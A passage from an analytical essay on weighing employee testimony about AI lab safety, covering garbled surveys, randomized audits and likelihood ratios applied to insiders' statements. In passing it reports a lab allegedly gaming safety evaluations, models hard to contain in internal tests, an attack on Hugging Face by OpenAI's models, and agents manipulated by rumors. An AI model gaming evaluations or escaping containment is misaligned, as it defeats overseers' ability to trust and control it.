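| No | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| Total | 1,000 | 360 | 640 |

An analyst who sees only the last row can recover the share of employees who answered "yes":

true rate = (recorded rate − *g*) / (1 − *g*) = (0.36 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.20.

Here *g* is the share of "no" answers that the software changes. Subtracting *g* from the recorded rate removes slightly too much, because the software leaves "yes" answers unchanged. Dividing by 1 − *g* corrects for this. The "true" rate is the share who chose to answer "yes," so it is still too low if some people were afraid to.

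If the records leaked, a manager would see 360 employees marked "yes" and know that 160 of them had said "no," so each of the 360 would have a 56 percent chance of having really complained. The protection is stronger for rarer complaints. If only 2 percent of employees had answered "yes," a recorded "yes" would have a 9 percent chance of being real. Employees also have less reason to keep quiet, since a fifth of those who say "no" will be recorded as "yes" anyway.

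Garbling makes the estimate less precise. Suppose 8 of 400 respondents, or 2 percent, answer "yes," and the software changes each "no" to "yes" with a probability of 20 percent. Chance variation in the number of changed answers adds a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is more than the rate being measured. Boudreau and colleagues reduce this error by fixing in advance how many records are set to "yes." If the software sets exactly 80 of the 400 records to "yes" before anyone answers, the only uncertainty is how many of the 8 people who answer "yes" are among those 80, and the added standard error falls to about 0.35 points.

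Fixing the number of preset records can weaken the protection if that number leaks. If exactly two records in a team of ten were preset to show a complaint, three recorded complaints would prove that somebody had complained. Boudreau and colleagues accepted this risk because they wanted precise figures for each team, but they think fully random garbling may be better where leaks are a serious danger.

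### What the garment workers reported

The survey in Bangladesh was also an experiment on how to ask. Interviewers read out three lists of actions, covering threats, physical harassment such as hitting or slapping, and sexual harassment. For each list, they asked workers whether their supervisor had done any of these things in the past year. Workers answered "yes" or "no" without saying which.

Boudreau and colleagues randomly divided the 2,245 workers into nine groups, which received different combinations of three changes to the ordinary survey. Some interviewers explained that the system would record at least one in five answers as "yes." Some chatted about family and hobbies to build rapport, in a shorter or a longer version. Some left out the questions about the worker's team and supervisor to make the answers harder to trace. Interviewers asked the comparison group direct questions,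 including the usual ones about their team, without the extra conversation.

| Type of harassment | Reported in the comparison group | Increase from garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

The relative increases for physical and sexual harassment are so large partly because the starting rates are very low. In a comparison group of about 400 workers, 1.5 percent is only six people. The increases are less dramatic when all the directly questioned groups are compared with all the garbled ones. In that comparison, garbling roughly tripled reports of physical harassment, from 1.9 to 5.7 percent, and of sexual harassment, from 2.8 to 7.7 percent. It raised reports of threats from 8.7 to 13.5 percent.

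The other two changes did much less. Chatting with workers had no statistically significant effect overall, although it may have encouraged women to report and discouraged men. All the interviewers were women, and Boudreau and colleagues suspect that small talk with an unknown woman made some men suspicious. Leaving out the questions about teams may have slightly increased reports of physical harassment, but it didn't affect reports of the other two kinds, and without those questions the researchers couldn't work out how many supervisors were involved. Some evidence suggested that these changes helped when combined with garbling, which would make sense because garbling protects only people who believe that the interviewer will do as promised.

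Garbling is hard to explain over the phone, and these workers had less than seven years of schooling on average, so some might have said "yes" out of confusion. The interviewers therefore asked two questions to check understanding, and about 9 percent of workers got at least one wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues treated all of those workers as having answered "no," garbling still increased each kind of report by 3.6 to 3.8 points.

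It was also possible that the explanation had simply made the survey seem more trustworthy. To test this, the interviewers asked everyone one more sensitive question, whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave, and recorded all the answers as given. Workers in the garbled groups were no more likely to say "yes", so the protection itself seems to have made the difference. The researchers dropped all 101 interviews by one interviewer who had not followed the procedure for entering answers.

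The company's own complaint channels would have revealed much less harassment. In the groups that answered directly, interviewers asked workers who reported harassment whether they had also used an internal channel. Boudreau and colleagues used the replies to calculate that the company would have known of physical harassment against about 1 percent of workers and sexual harassment against 1.9 percent. The garbled estimates were nearly six times and four times as high. The number of internal safety reports an AI company publishes may also understate what its staff have seen, though the gap may be larger or smaller there.

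In the survey, at least one worker reported threats in 72 percent of teams, sexual harassment in 40 percent and physical harassment in 25 percent. These shares would probably have been higher if the garbled groups had included more than about seven workers per team. Among teams with one report of sexual harassment, only 8 percent had a second, so a company that waited for two complaints before acting would have missed most cases. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, the researchers advised the managers that changing supervisors' behavior might be less costly than firing everyone responsible.

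Researchers could use hard garbling at an AI company for any yes-or-no question, such as whether a manager had asked the respondent to shorten a safety test in the past year. It would be less useful for vague questions about culture, which people may interpret differently. It also makes false complaints safer. Boudreau and colleagues assumed there were none, which is reasonable when complaining carries as much stigma as reporting sexual harassment does in Bangladesh. That assumption may not hold in a dispute over a product launch, where some employees might want the numbers to look bad.

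Respondents also have to trust the outside body to garble the answers as it promised, and software engineers might well ask to inspect the code. If respondents don't trust it, Boudreau and colleagues think Warner's method may work better in a one-off survey, because respondents control the die themselves.

### Hiding which report led to an audit

Garbling protects answers stored in a database, but an inspection that follows a complaint can still reveal who complained, unless the regulator also inspects at random. In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) worked out how much randomness is needed to protect a single report, and whether the auditor can still respond to what employees say.

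In their model, an auditor receives confidential reports about several organizations and repeatedly chooses one to audit. The organizations see every audit but none of the reports. Richter and Kusner assume the worst case, in which the organization trying to find the whistleblower knows how the auditor makes decisions and knows about every report except the one whose existence it is trying to determine.

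They measure protection by *δ* (delta), the most that one report can change the probability of any pattern of audits. If the organization is completely unsure whether an employee reported it, watching the audits can raise its chance of guessing correctly from 50 percent to at most 50 percent plus half of *δ*, or 55 percent when *δ* is 0.1. This technique, known as differential privacy, also protects individuals in published statistics.

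Richter and Kusner proved that an auditor gains little by auditing the organization with the most reports some of the time and picking one at random otherwise. A single report can decide which organization has the most, so to hide that report, the auditor must nearly always choose at random. With six companies and *δ* at 0.1, at least 88 percent of choices must be random. The auditor then picks the most-reported company at most 27 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for an auditor who ignores reports. These figures are the same whether that company leads by one report or by a hundred.

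Their alternative is to add random noise to the number of reports. The auditor keeps a noisy running count for each company, audits the company with the highest count, and then restarts that company's count from zero. The noise hides a single report but not a large lead. With the same six companies, the same protection and a plan for 12 audits, the noise in the first counts has a standard deviation of about 5.4 reports, according to Richter and Kusner's formulas. If one company leads all the others by 20 reports, the auditor picks it about 98 percent of the time. In simulations of a series of audits, the method did nearly as well as an auditor who always chose the company with the most reports.

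The method helps much less when reports are rare. If there has been only one report, the company it concerns has about a 21 percent chance of being audited first, barely more than the 17 percent it would have without the report. This follows from the guarantee, since an auditor who reliably acted on one report would reveal it. But the most valuable report about an AI company may well be a single one with documents attached, and the method gives it the same weight as a vague complaint. A regulator would need another way to handle such reports, and the employee should know that this other way offers less protection.

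Richter and Kusner list further limits. They had no data from real audits, so their evidence consists of proofs and simulations. The protection weakens in proportion to the number of reports one person files. Employees have to trust the auditor to keep the reports secret. Clues outside the model can also identify an employee, for instance if the inspectors ask only about the test that the employee complained about.

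### Asking the staff of AI labs

Published attempts to reach silent employees at AI companies have relied on people who agreed to talk rather than a random sample. The best-known early example is a March 2024 report that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, a small company. Perrigo (2024) reported in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* that Gladstone had spoken with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Gladstone published some of their concerns without naming the people or their companies.

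One person said their lab was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another feared that a lab that expected to build human-level AI soon had no adequate way to contain it. The report also said that many technical staff privately thought their labs' security was too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing models. A source with direct knowledge of one lab believed it was gaming safety evaluations by adjusting its models to pass questions known in advance.

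These interviews reached people whom open letters had missed. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of them expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they spoke publicly. This evidence about why people were silent came three months before *A Right to Warn*, but we can learn little from it about how many were worried. The 200 experts included people from outside the labs, so we can't use that number to calculate the share of lab staff who were worried. Harris also described the project as a "clearing house for the concerns" of researchers who doubted where their organizations were heading, and a project with that reputation will attract such people. He said that those who followed the risks most closely were often the most worried. That could be because knowledge causes worry, or because worried people choose to work on risk.

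The claims about particular labs are harder to use because the labs aren't named. Readers who don't know which lab supposedly gamed its evaluations can't compare the claim with that lab's documents, and the lab can't answer it. Two criticisms of "one lab" may or may not concern the same company. Leaving out the names protects the source well but prevents readers from judging any single organization.

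The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has also interviewed current and former lab employees. Its *Call on AI Companies* reported that many of them didn't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One person felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI also said that every insider it had spoken to wanted companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. People who talk to a whistleblowing organization are likely to care about such policies, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems.

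AIWI has since opened an anonymous survey to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The main part takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. The questions cover which concerns employees might raise, what discourages them from speaking, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels people use. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer, and can arrange an interview separately.

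An anonymous survey can't ask respondents to prove their identity, so AIWI uses indirect checks to keep out impostors. It recruits through what it calls verified entry points, which give a first indication of where a respondent works. The survey includes trivial questions that only someone inside these organizations should be able to answer. AIWI also looks for unusual patterns in how people move through the survey, and removes contradictory answers afterward. These checks conflict somewhat with its privacy promises. The survey page advertises "no metadata collection," but also says that AIWI monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The promise may cover only metadata that could identify someone, but a nervous employee deciding whether to take part might not assume that.

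AIWI intends to publish a report on the results but does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Because the survey uses an open link, its respondents will have selected themselves. Suppose 30 percent of all lab staff are concerned, but the link spreads mostly through people interested in AI safety and reaches 1,000 lab employees, half of whom are concerned. If 10 percent of the concerned employees respond and 2 percent of the others do, AIWI will receive 60 answers, 50 of them from concerned employees, and the survey would put concern at 83 percent. Identity checks would not correct this bias, because they only establish that respondents work at a lab.

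An open link also rules out most remedies for missing answers. AIWI can't calculate a response rate without knowing how many people saw the link, and it has no list of non-respondents to follow up with. It could compare early with late answers, but a late answer may only mean someone heard about the survey late. Because people may leave out their employer's name, the results for any one company would come from those willing to identify it.

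The survey can still help with what AIWI says it mainly wants to learn, which is how employees raise concerns and what stops them. AIWI does not plan to rank companies. If 20 verified employees of different labs independently describe the same obstacle in a reporting system, the obstacle probably exists, even if nobody knows how many colleagues have faced it. The answers could also help someone write the questions for a later random survey.

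News coverage often turns a survey of volunteers or a loosely defined group into a statement about a whole workforce. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on a poll by Movchan Agency in which 82 percent of "AI workers" had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Of those, 42 percent cited fear of being blacklisted and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity. The headline mentions only safety, but the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so someone who once kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count toward the 82 percent.

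We also can't apply the figure to OpenAI or Anthropic without knowing who counted as an AI worker and how the agency found them. In the same poll, 72 percent said they would personally support a memorandum to pause work on AI capabilities. That is far above the share of staff at any lab who signed "Pacing the Frontier", though the letter's request was smaller. The gap might be because answering a poll is safer than signing a letter, or because the poll reached different people. Polling a random sample of one lab's staff, with an outside body holding the answers, could show which explanation is right.

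The labs are in the best position to arrange a survey of their staff. AIWI has asked them to publish how many of their employees know about, understand and trust their internal reporting systems, along with the results of independent audits. They already have the staff lists and could do this without revealing trade secrets. But they may not be eager to help. The Information reported that some companies supported AIWI after its founding, but that the first reaction to its work was not entirely friendly. A company that commissions a survey should commit to publishing the results before it sees them, because otherwise outsiders will hear mostly about the surveys that went well.

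## When agreement between speakers with different motives counts for more

Until somebody surveys a lab's staff properly, outsiders have to rely on the few people who have spoken. Their agreement can't show how common a view is, but it can make a particular claim very likely to be true, provided they would not all be wrong for the same reason.

### Three speakers and one source

Suppose three employees each say that their company skipped a required safety test. Each would say so with a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so a single statement has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the three speak independently, the probability that all three make the claim is 0.6³ = 0.216 if it is true and 0.2³ = 0.008 if it is false. The ratio is then 27, and a reader who started at 50 percent should move to about 96 percent. But if two of them are only repeating what the third told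 them, their statements add no evidence, so the ratio stays at 3 and the reader should move only to 75 percent.

Multiplying the ratios requires conditional independence, which means that once we know whether the claim is true, one speaker's statement does not change the probability of another's. Good witnesses will still tend to agree, because they saw the same event. The condition rules out any other connection between their statements, such as a rumor that all three heard.

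Readers seldom know whether there was such a rumor. If the chance of a shared source is 30 percent, the probability of three matching statements is

if the claim is true: 0.7 × 0.216 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.331

if the claim is false: 0.7 × 0.008 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.066

and the ratio falls from 27 to about 5. Three false statements are very unlikely to arise by coincidence, so even a small chance of a shared source accounts for most of the ways they could arise.

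| Chance of a shared source | Likelihood ratio | Reader's estimate (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 96% |
| 5% | 13 | 93% |
| 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 30% | 5 | 83% |
| 100% | 3 | 75% |

People easily lose track of where a claim came from once others have summarized it, and so does software. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested groups of AI agents that read the same feed. The groups accepted a rumor more than half the time, even when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. The paper suggests recording which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent has added. Newspaper readers can do something similar by separating what a speaker saw from what they heard or inferred.

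The ratio of 27 also assumes that the reader picked the three people before knowing what they would say. When speakers volunteer, the silence of the others is evidence too. Suppose each of a company's 1,000 employees has a 0.6 percent chance of making the claim in public if it is true and a 0.2 percent chance if it is false. Each statement still has a ratio of 3, but we should expect about six statements if the claim is true and two if it is false. If exactly three people speak, the ratio is about 0.5, so the claim has become somewhat less likely, because the silence of the other 997 outweighs the three statements. This calculation assumes that all 1,000 are equally able to know, which is rarely right. If only five people worked on the test, three statements are much stronger evidence.

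### What different motives add

Different motives make agreement stronger evidence when no single motive would lead all the speakers to make the same false claim. A reader can check this by assuming the claim is false and asking what could have led each speaker to make it.

In the example, each speaker makes a false claim 20 percent of the time. Suppose they do so only when angry about pay, that each is angry half the time, and that an angry speaker has a 40 percent chance of making the claim. If the speakers become angry independently, the ratio is still 27. If one pay dispute angers all three at once, the chance that all of them make the false claim is half of 0.4³, or 0.032. The ratio then drops to 6.75, even though each speaker alone is as trustworthy as before.

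People with different job titles can still share a motive. An engineer and a vice president who own the same kind of shares may have the same reason to exaggerate. Agreement can count for more even when both speakers have selfish motives, as long as those motives differ. A fired engineer who wants revenge and a competitor who wants customers both gain from calling a company careless, but each would need a separate reason to make a false claim, unless the competitor is now paying the engineer. Agreement is most convincing between people whose interests conflict, such as the engineer and the manager who fired them, because a false claim that helps one will usually hurt the other.

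Honest mistakes are another matter. If everyone read the same faulty test report, they will all be wrong together whatever their motives are.

### Statements against interest

Courts have long given extra weight to statements that harm the speaker. The US Federal Rules of Evidence generally exclude second-hand statements, but when the speaker can't testify, they allow a statement so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

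In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the parts of a confession that hurt the speaker. Police had found cocaine in a man's rental car, and he told an agent that he was transporting it for someone else. Admitting that he knew about the drugs hurt him, but naming another person as the owner might have helped him. Readers can apply the same test to each sentence of an employee's testimony.

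Risk to the speaker makes a claim more credible only if it deters false claims more than true ones. Suppose the chance that an employee makes a claim is 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, a ratio of 3. If a threat of dismissal halves both chances, to 0.3 and 0.1, the ratio is still 3. If they instead fell to 0.3 and 0.02, for instance because the employee expects an investigation to expose a lie, the ratio would be 15.

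What a person gains or loses by calling a company careless about safety depends on their position.

| Speaker | Possible gains | Possible losses |
|---|---|---|
| Former employee | Attention, revenge, work with the company's critics | The value of any shares they kept, references, friendships, a lawsuit over confidentiality |
| Current employee | More resources for their own team, less blame if something goes wrong | Job, promotion, shares they have not yet earned |
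| Executive | Regulation that hurts smaller rivals, a reputation for candor | Sales, the company's valuation, personal liability |
| Litigant | Damages or a settlement | Legal costs, punishment for lying under oath |

Whether a former employee still owns shares matters a great deal. A litigant nearly always speaks in their own interest, but the other side can question them and both sides can demand documents, so a lawsuit may produce much better evidence than the complaint that started it. An executive's interest depends on the audience. Calling a model dangerous may alarm a regulator but impress an investor, and the executive may have either in mind.

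### The debate over varied evidence

In philosophy of science, the variety-of-evidence thesis is the idea that varied evidence supports a claim better than the same amount of uniform evidence, other things being equal. In the early 2000s, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann used a probability model to show that the thesis can fail.

In a simple version of their model, a source is either reliable, and always reports the truth, or unreliable, and answers at random. If a source has a 20 percent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one says "yes" 10 percent of the time whatever the truth is, then one "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Two separate sources saying "yes" have a combined ratio of 3.5², or about 12. If the same source says "yes" twice, the ratio is 26. A source that guesses would say "yes" twice only 1 percent of the time, so the repetition suggests that the source isn't guessing.

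François Claveau objected in 2013 that unreliable sources are often biased rather than random. If an unreliable source has a 10 percent chance of being one that always says "yes," its second "yes" adds no information. The ratio for one source that speaks twice falls to 3.5, while two separate sources still reach 12, as the variety-of-evidence thesis predicts. Employees are usually closer to Claveau's version, since someone with a grudge brings the same bias to every interview.

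Claveau only partly defended the thesis. When he allowed sources to be partly independent, more independence sometimes gave weaker support, as Bovens and Hartmann had argued. This can happen with the same numbers. Suppose two engineers on one team either both have access to the test results or both lack it, and without access each relies on a separate prejudice. Their agreement has a ratio of 26, compared with 12 for two people from unrelated departments whose access is also unrelated. Shared access makes the engineers' agreement a sign that both of them know something, whereas a shared prejudice would have made it nearly worthless.

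A more varied group of speakers can also provide worse evidence if its members know less. For example, an outsider might replace a well-informed second witness with someone from the sales department for the sake of balance.

### When everyone agrees

Perfect agreement can even lower confidence when there is a small chance that something has corrupted all the evidence at once, as Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues calculated in *Too good to be true* (2016).

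One of their examples is a police line-up. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. They also assumed that 1 percent of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. The table shows the results of these assumptions when the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent.

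| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Chance of guilt if no line-ups are biased | Chance of guilt if 1% are biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 59% |

If 1 percent of line-ups are biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at three matching witnesses and never reaches 95 percent. Ten unbiased witnesses would almost certainly not all pick the same person, even if that person were guilty, so ten matching identifications are mainly evidence of a biased line-up. Gunn and colleagues found that ten witnesses are less convincing than three even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased. They connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, which acquitted a defendant if all of its judges found him guilty. The Talmud's own explanation is that the court had to wait a day in case someone found an argument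 for the defense.

The shared-source example has the same property. With a 30 percent chance of a rumor, the likelihood ratio falls from 5 with three speakers to 3.1 with ten.

Unanimity is suspicious only when a flaw shared by all the accounts would produce agreement more reliably than the truth would. If every employee says the office burned down, their agreement is no reason to doubt it. Honest colleagues would probably differ on whether a launch was rushed, so a group that agreed on every detail might have met beforehand. Pressure to sign can also produce near-unanimity, and Aschenbrenner described such pressure in the case of the OpenAI staff's threat to quit.

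### Accusers who wait for each other

In a 2020 model of sexual misconduct allegations, the economists Frances Xu Lee and Wing Suen assumed that real victims and false accusers face the same costs and benefits when they speak. But because offenders tend to repeat the offense, a real victim has reason to think that other victims may come forward, while a false accuser has less reason to expect support. Real victims are therefore more willing to speak, and the public can give some credence even to a lone accusation.

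In Lee and Suen's model, some people wait to see whether anyone else speaks, which explains why many reports come late, and the public is right to give these late reports less weight. The model would also apply to a manager who regularly skips safety tests, since the first engineer to complain could expect others to have seen the same thing, but it fits a single bad decision less well.

Harry Pei and Bruno Strulovici studied witnesses who risk retaliation and know that one accusation may not be enough to convict. Such a witness wants to speak only if others will, so the decision depends partly on what the witness expects the others to do and reveals less about what the witness saw.

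Agreement can be much weaker evidence when some speakers follow others. Suppose that one employee's statement makes it easier for colleagues to speak, and the probability that each makes the same claim rises to 0.8 if it is true and 0.5 if it is false. Each colleague's statement then has a ratio of only 1.6, and three speakers together reach about 7.7 instead of 27. If the colleagues had their own evidence and were only waiting until it was safer to speak, the two probabilities might rise in proportion, say to 0.9 and 0.3, and the combined ratio would still be 27. A reader therefore needs to know whether the colleagues had the evidence before the first person spoke.

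Followers may also stop relying on their own judgment. Suppose everyone's private evidence is right 70 percent of the time, and the first two people to speak report what theirs suggests. If both say the company is careless, a third person whose own evidence suggests otherwise should still think the first two are 70 percent likely to be right, and will repeat the claim. Statements after that add no information. Economists call this an information cascade.

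### What Coxon, Hubinger and Marks said

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, and Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety research teams, soon replied publicly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) presented the three as insiders with the same warning, but they did not all say the same things.

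| Claim | Coxon | Hubinger | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Yes, by the end of the decade | Yes; his own estimate is above 10% within ten years | Yes, possibly in the next few years |
| Nobody yet knows how to make superintelligent AI safe | Called current safety work inadequate | Anthropic has no plan yet and is not clearly on track | No existing method can robustly align AI |
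| Companies continue because they fear their rivals | Yes | Did not address it | Yes, and for commercial reasons |
| Senior people sound calmer in public than in private | Yes | Did not address it | Said only that senior staff are more worried |
| Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly | Yes | Said Anthropic "is trying its best" | Did not say so |
| OpenAI's staff have not taken in what is at stake | Yes | Did not address it | Did not address it |

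Hubinger's reply began "Jacob is correct here" and repeated Coxon's phrase about what AI developers "earnestly believe." He seems to have been confirming that sentence, not the whole thread. Marks called the thread well worth reading and gave his own account, noting that he was not speaking for Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate," a phrase that leaves unclear which parts he meant.

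The accusation that Anthropic is irresponsible therefore comes from Coxon alone, and he qualified it. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had worked there for only four months. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) also noted that he never called either company's safety work fake. His claim is a judgment about whether anyone should be in this race, so more witnesses could not settle it as they could settle whether a test took place.

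Coxon's criticism of OpenAI is based on much longer experience. None of the Anthropic employees confirmed it, and their confirmation would have meant little because their company competes with OpenAI.

### Shared colleagues and shared beliefs

The three speakers differ in ways that should make their agreement more informative. Coxon had left the company and had worked on making models more capable, while Hubinger and Marks still worked there on making them safe. But all three had been colleagues and had probably seen much of the same internal evidence, and Hubinger and Marks were responding to Coxon. The Next Web described Hubinger's statement as unprompted, which is true only in that no reporter had asked for it.

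How much these connections matter depends on the claim. They matter little for the claim that people at the labs believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger knows what he believes, and if he and his colleagues all got the idea from the same books, they still believe it. The belief was also already known, and Gizmodo pointed out that Coxon acknowledged he was not revealing any secrets about the views of the industry's leaders. It is harder to say how many employees share the belief. Marks wrote that worry generally increases with seniority and that "many" staff desperately want to slow down, but he gave no numbers.

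The connections among the three speakers matter a great deal for the claim that AI could kill everyone, because a shared belief could make all three wrong at once. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, guessed that an ideology of technological salvation had influenced Altman, Amodei and many of their employees. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), traced the same fears to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. If they are right, agreement about extinction among three lab employees is closer to one independent opinion than to three.

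Some evidence comes from outside this circle. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, noted that the typical estimate of extinction risk in the AI Impacts poll rose from 5 percent to 10 percent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. That is close to Hubinger's figure and comes from people at many institutions, though they may also have read the same books. None of these numbers is a measurement, and The Next Web pointed out that many serious researchers put the risk far lower.

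The claim about safety methods has better support. Hubinger leads the work he was describing, so he would know if Anthropic had a plan for superintelligence, and an outsider looking for someone to ask would have picked him in advance. His admission also reflects badly on his own team's progress, so by the rule in *Williamson* it deserves more weight than his remark that Anthropic is trying its best, which a loyal employee would say anyway. If the head of alignment science had a 10 percent chance of saying this publicly when there was no plan and a 1 percent chance when there was one, the ratio would be 10. The true ratio may be lower, because a research leader can use an unsolved problem to argue for a bigger budget.

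Marks made the claim more precise, writing that the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment work that they can align their successors better than people can align current ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had expressed a similar hope two days before Coxon resigned, according to Nolan. Pachocki works for a competitor and was not answering Coxon, so his agreement is more informative than another reply from Anthropic would have been. It supports the narrow point that both labs are counting on future AI to help solve the problem, but it does not establish whether that is reckless.

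The size of the audience is not evidence for any of these claims. Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days, while a very similar post by Jan Leike in 2024 got 6.1 million and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, got about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributed much of the difference to timing, since the public had turned against data centers in the meantime. He also cited Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, which can happen as easily with a true warning as with a false one.

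### Does alarm sell the product?

Critics also objected that the warnings appeal to investors, because a technology that could end humanity must be very powerful. Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI hoped for more than $1 trillion. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that the warnings were part of the sales pitch whether or not the speakers intended it. Seymour used the term "criti-hype," coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it.

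Agreement between speakers in different positions may count for little if they share a financial motive. An executive, a researcher and a former employee who all hold shares would gain from a higher valuation, so each would have a reason to support a false claim that raised it.

Coxon is the hardest of them to fit into this account. He resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Mills that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He also said that he was leaving the industry. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which he criticized in the same post. That may have lost him money, or made him money if the critics are right about what impresses investors. Giving up so much is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

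The critics mostly accept that the employees are sincere. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger were speaking in good faith, and Serazio accepts that the risks may be real. A sincere warning that helps sales is no more likely to be false than one that hurts them. But a company's interests can affect which sincere statements the public hears. If a lab tolerates employees who talk about extinction and discourages those who talk about a badly run test, outsiders will hear more about extinction than about bad tests. Seymour called Hubinger's post officially sanctioned. Marks, at least, said he was writing in a personal capacity, and Anthropic had made no official response by the following day, according to The Next Web.

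The objection also applies much more to some claims than to others. "Our models may soon be more capable than people" is better advertising than "We don't know how to control them", because businesses want software that does what they ask, and admitting a lack of control invites regulators to step in. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarizes a discussion in which TechCrunch's editors disagreed about this. Kirsten Korosec thought that in the current market, investors might take danger as a sign of technical leadership and value a company more highly for it. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, looked to him like signs that companies had not fully mastered their own systems, not like carefully packaged publicity.

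## Applying the methods to AI lab safety culture

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks signed their names, so readers could check where they worked and what they stood to lose. Much of what the public learns about AI labs comes instead from people whom reporters don't name. The same methods apply to both kinds of testimony, and this order suits most cases:

1. Write down exactly what the speakers claim, and whether it concerns an event, the number of people who hold a view, or the way the organization treats safety.
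2. Count the speakers and compare them with the group who could have made the same claim.
3. List the filters between that group and the reader, including how a reporter found the sources.
4. Work out the lowest and highest prevalence that the count allows, then see how far each extra assumption narrows the range.
5. Imagine that the claim is false, and ask whether the people who said nothing would have behaved any differently.
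6. Ask what could have made all the speakers wrong at once.
7. Look for evidence that would exist even if no employee had volunteered anything.

When a speaker produces a document about a single event, a reader can go almost straight to the last step.

### The Axios report of November 2026

On November 24, 2026, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills cited "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates." The report makes at least four claims, and the sources support some much better than others.

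| Claim | Kind of claim | What the sources can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Staff are debating whether to release, or even train, stronger models | Event | That the debate exists |
| Many employees doubt that the strongest models can be safely released | Prevalence | That some employees do |
| The models are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests | Event | Depends on how many sources saw the tests |
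| Executives will choose profits over safety | Prediction about conduct | That some employees fear it |

The article's headline, "models too powerful to ever release", is stronger than its text, which says that some insiders think the problem can be fixed.

Two dozen sources are enough to show that a debate is going on, since a debate needs only a few participants. Senior people had also said similar things under their own names. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." Hubinger wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for Anthropic to keep safe.

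The word "many" is harder to interpret. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September and OpenAI planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, or about 13,300 in total. If the report relied on 25 sources and all were current employees with doubts, they would be about one in 530 employees. But Mills also spoke to people outside the two companies, so not all the sources were current employees. The report doesn't break the sources down by company or team, or give the number who held the doubts themselves.

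The whole workforce may also be the wrong group to compare the doubters with, since an accountant might know nothing about an unreleased model. If only 1,000 people knew enough to judge, 25 doubters would be 2.5 percent of them. But knowledge of such models may be fairly common at Anthropic, which disclosed in August that its staff used an unreleased model "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

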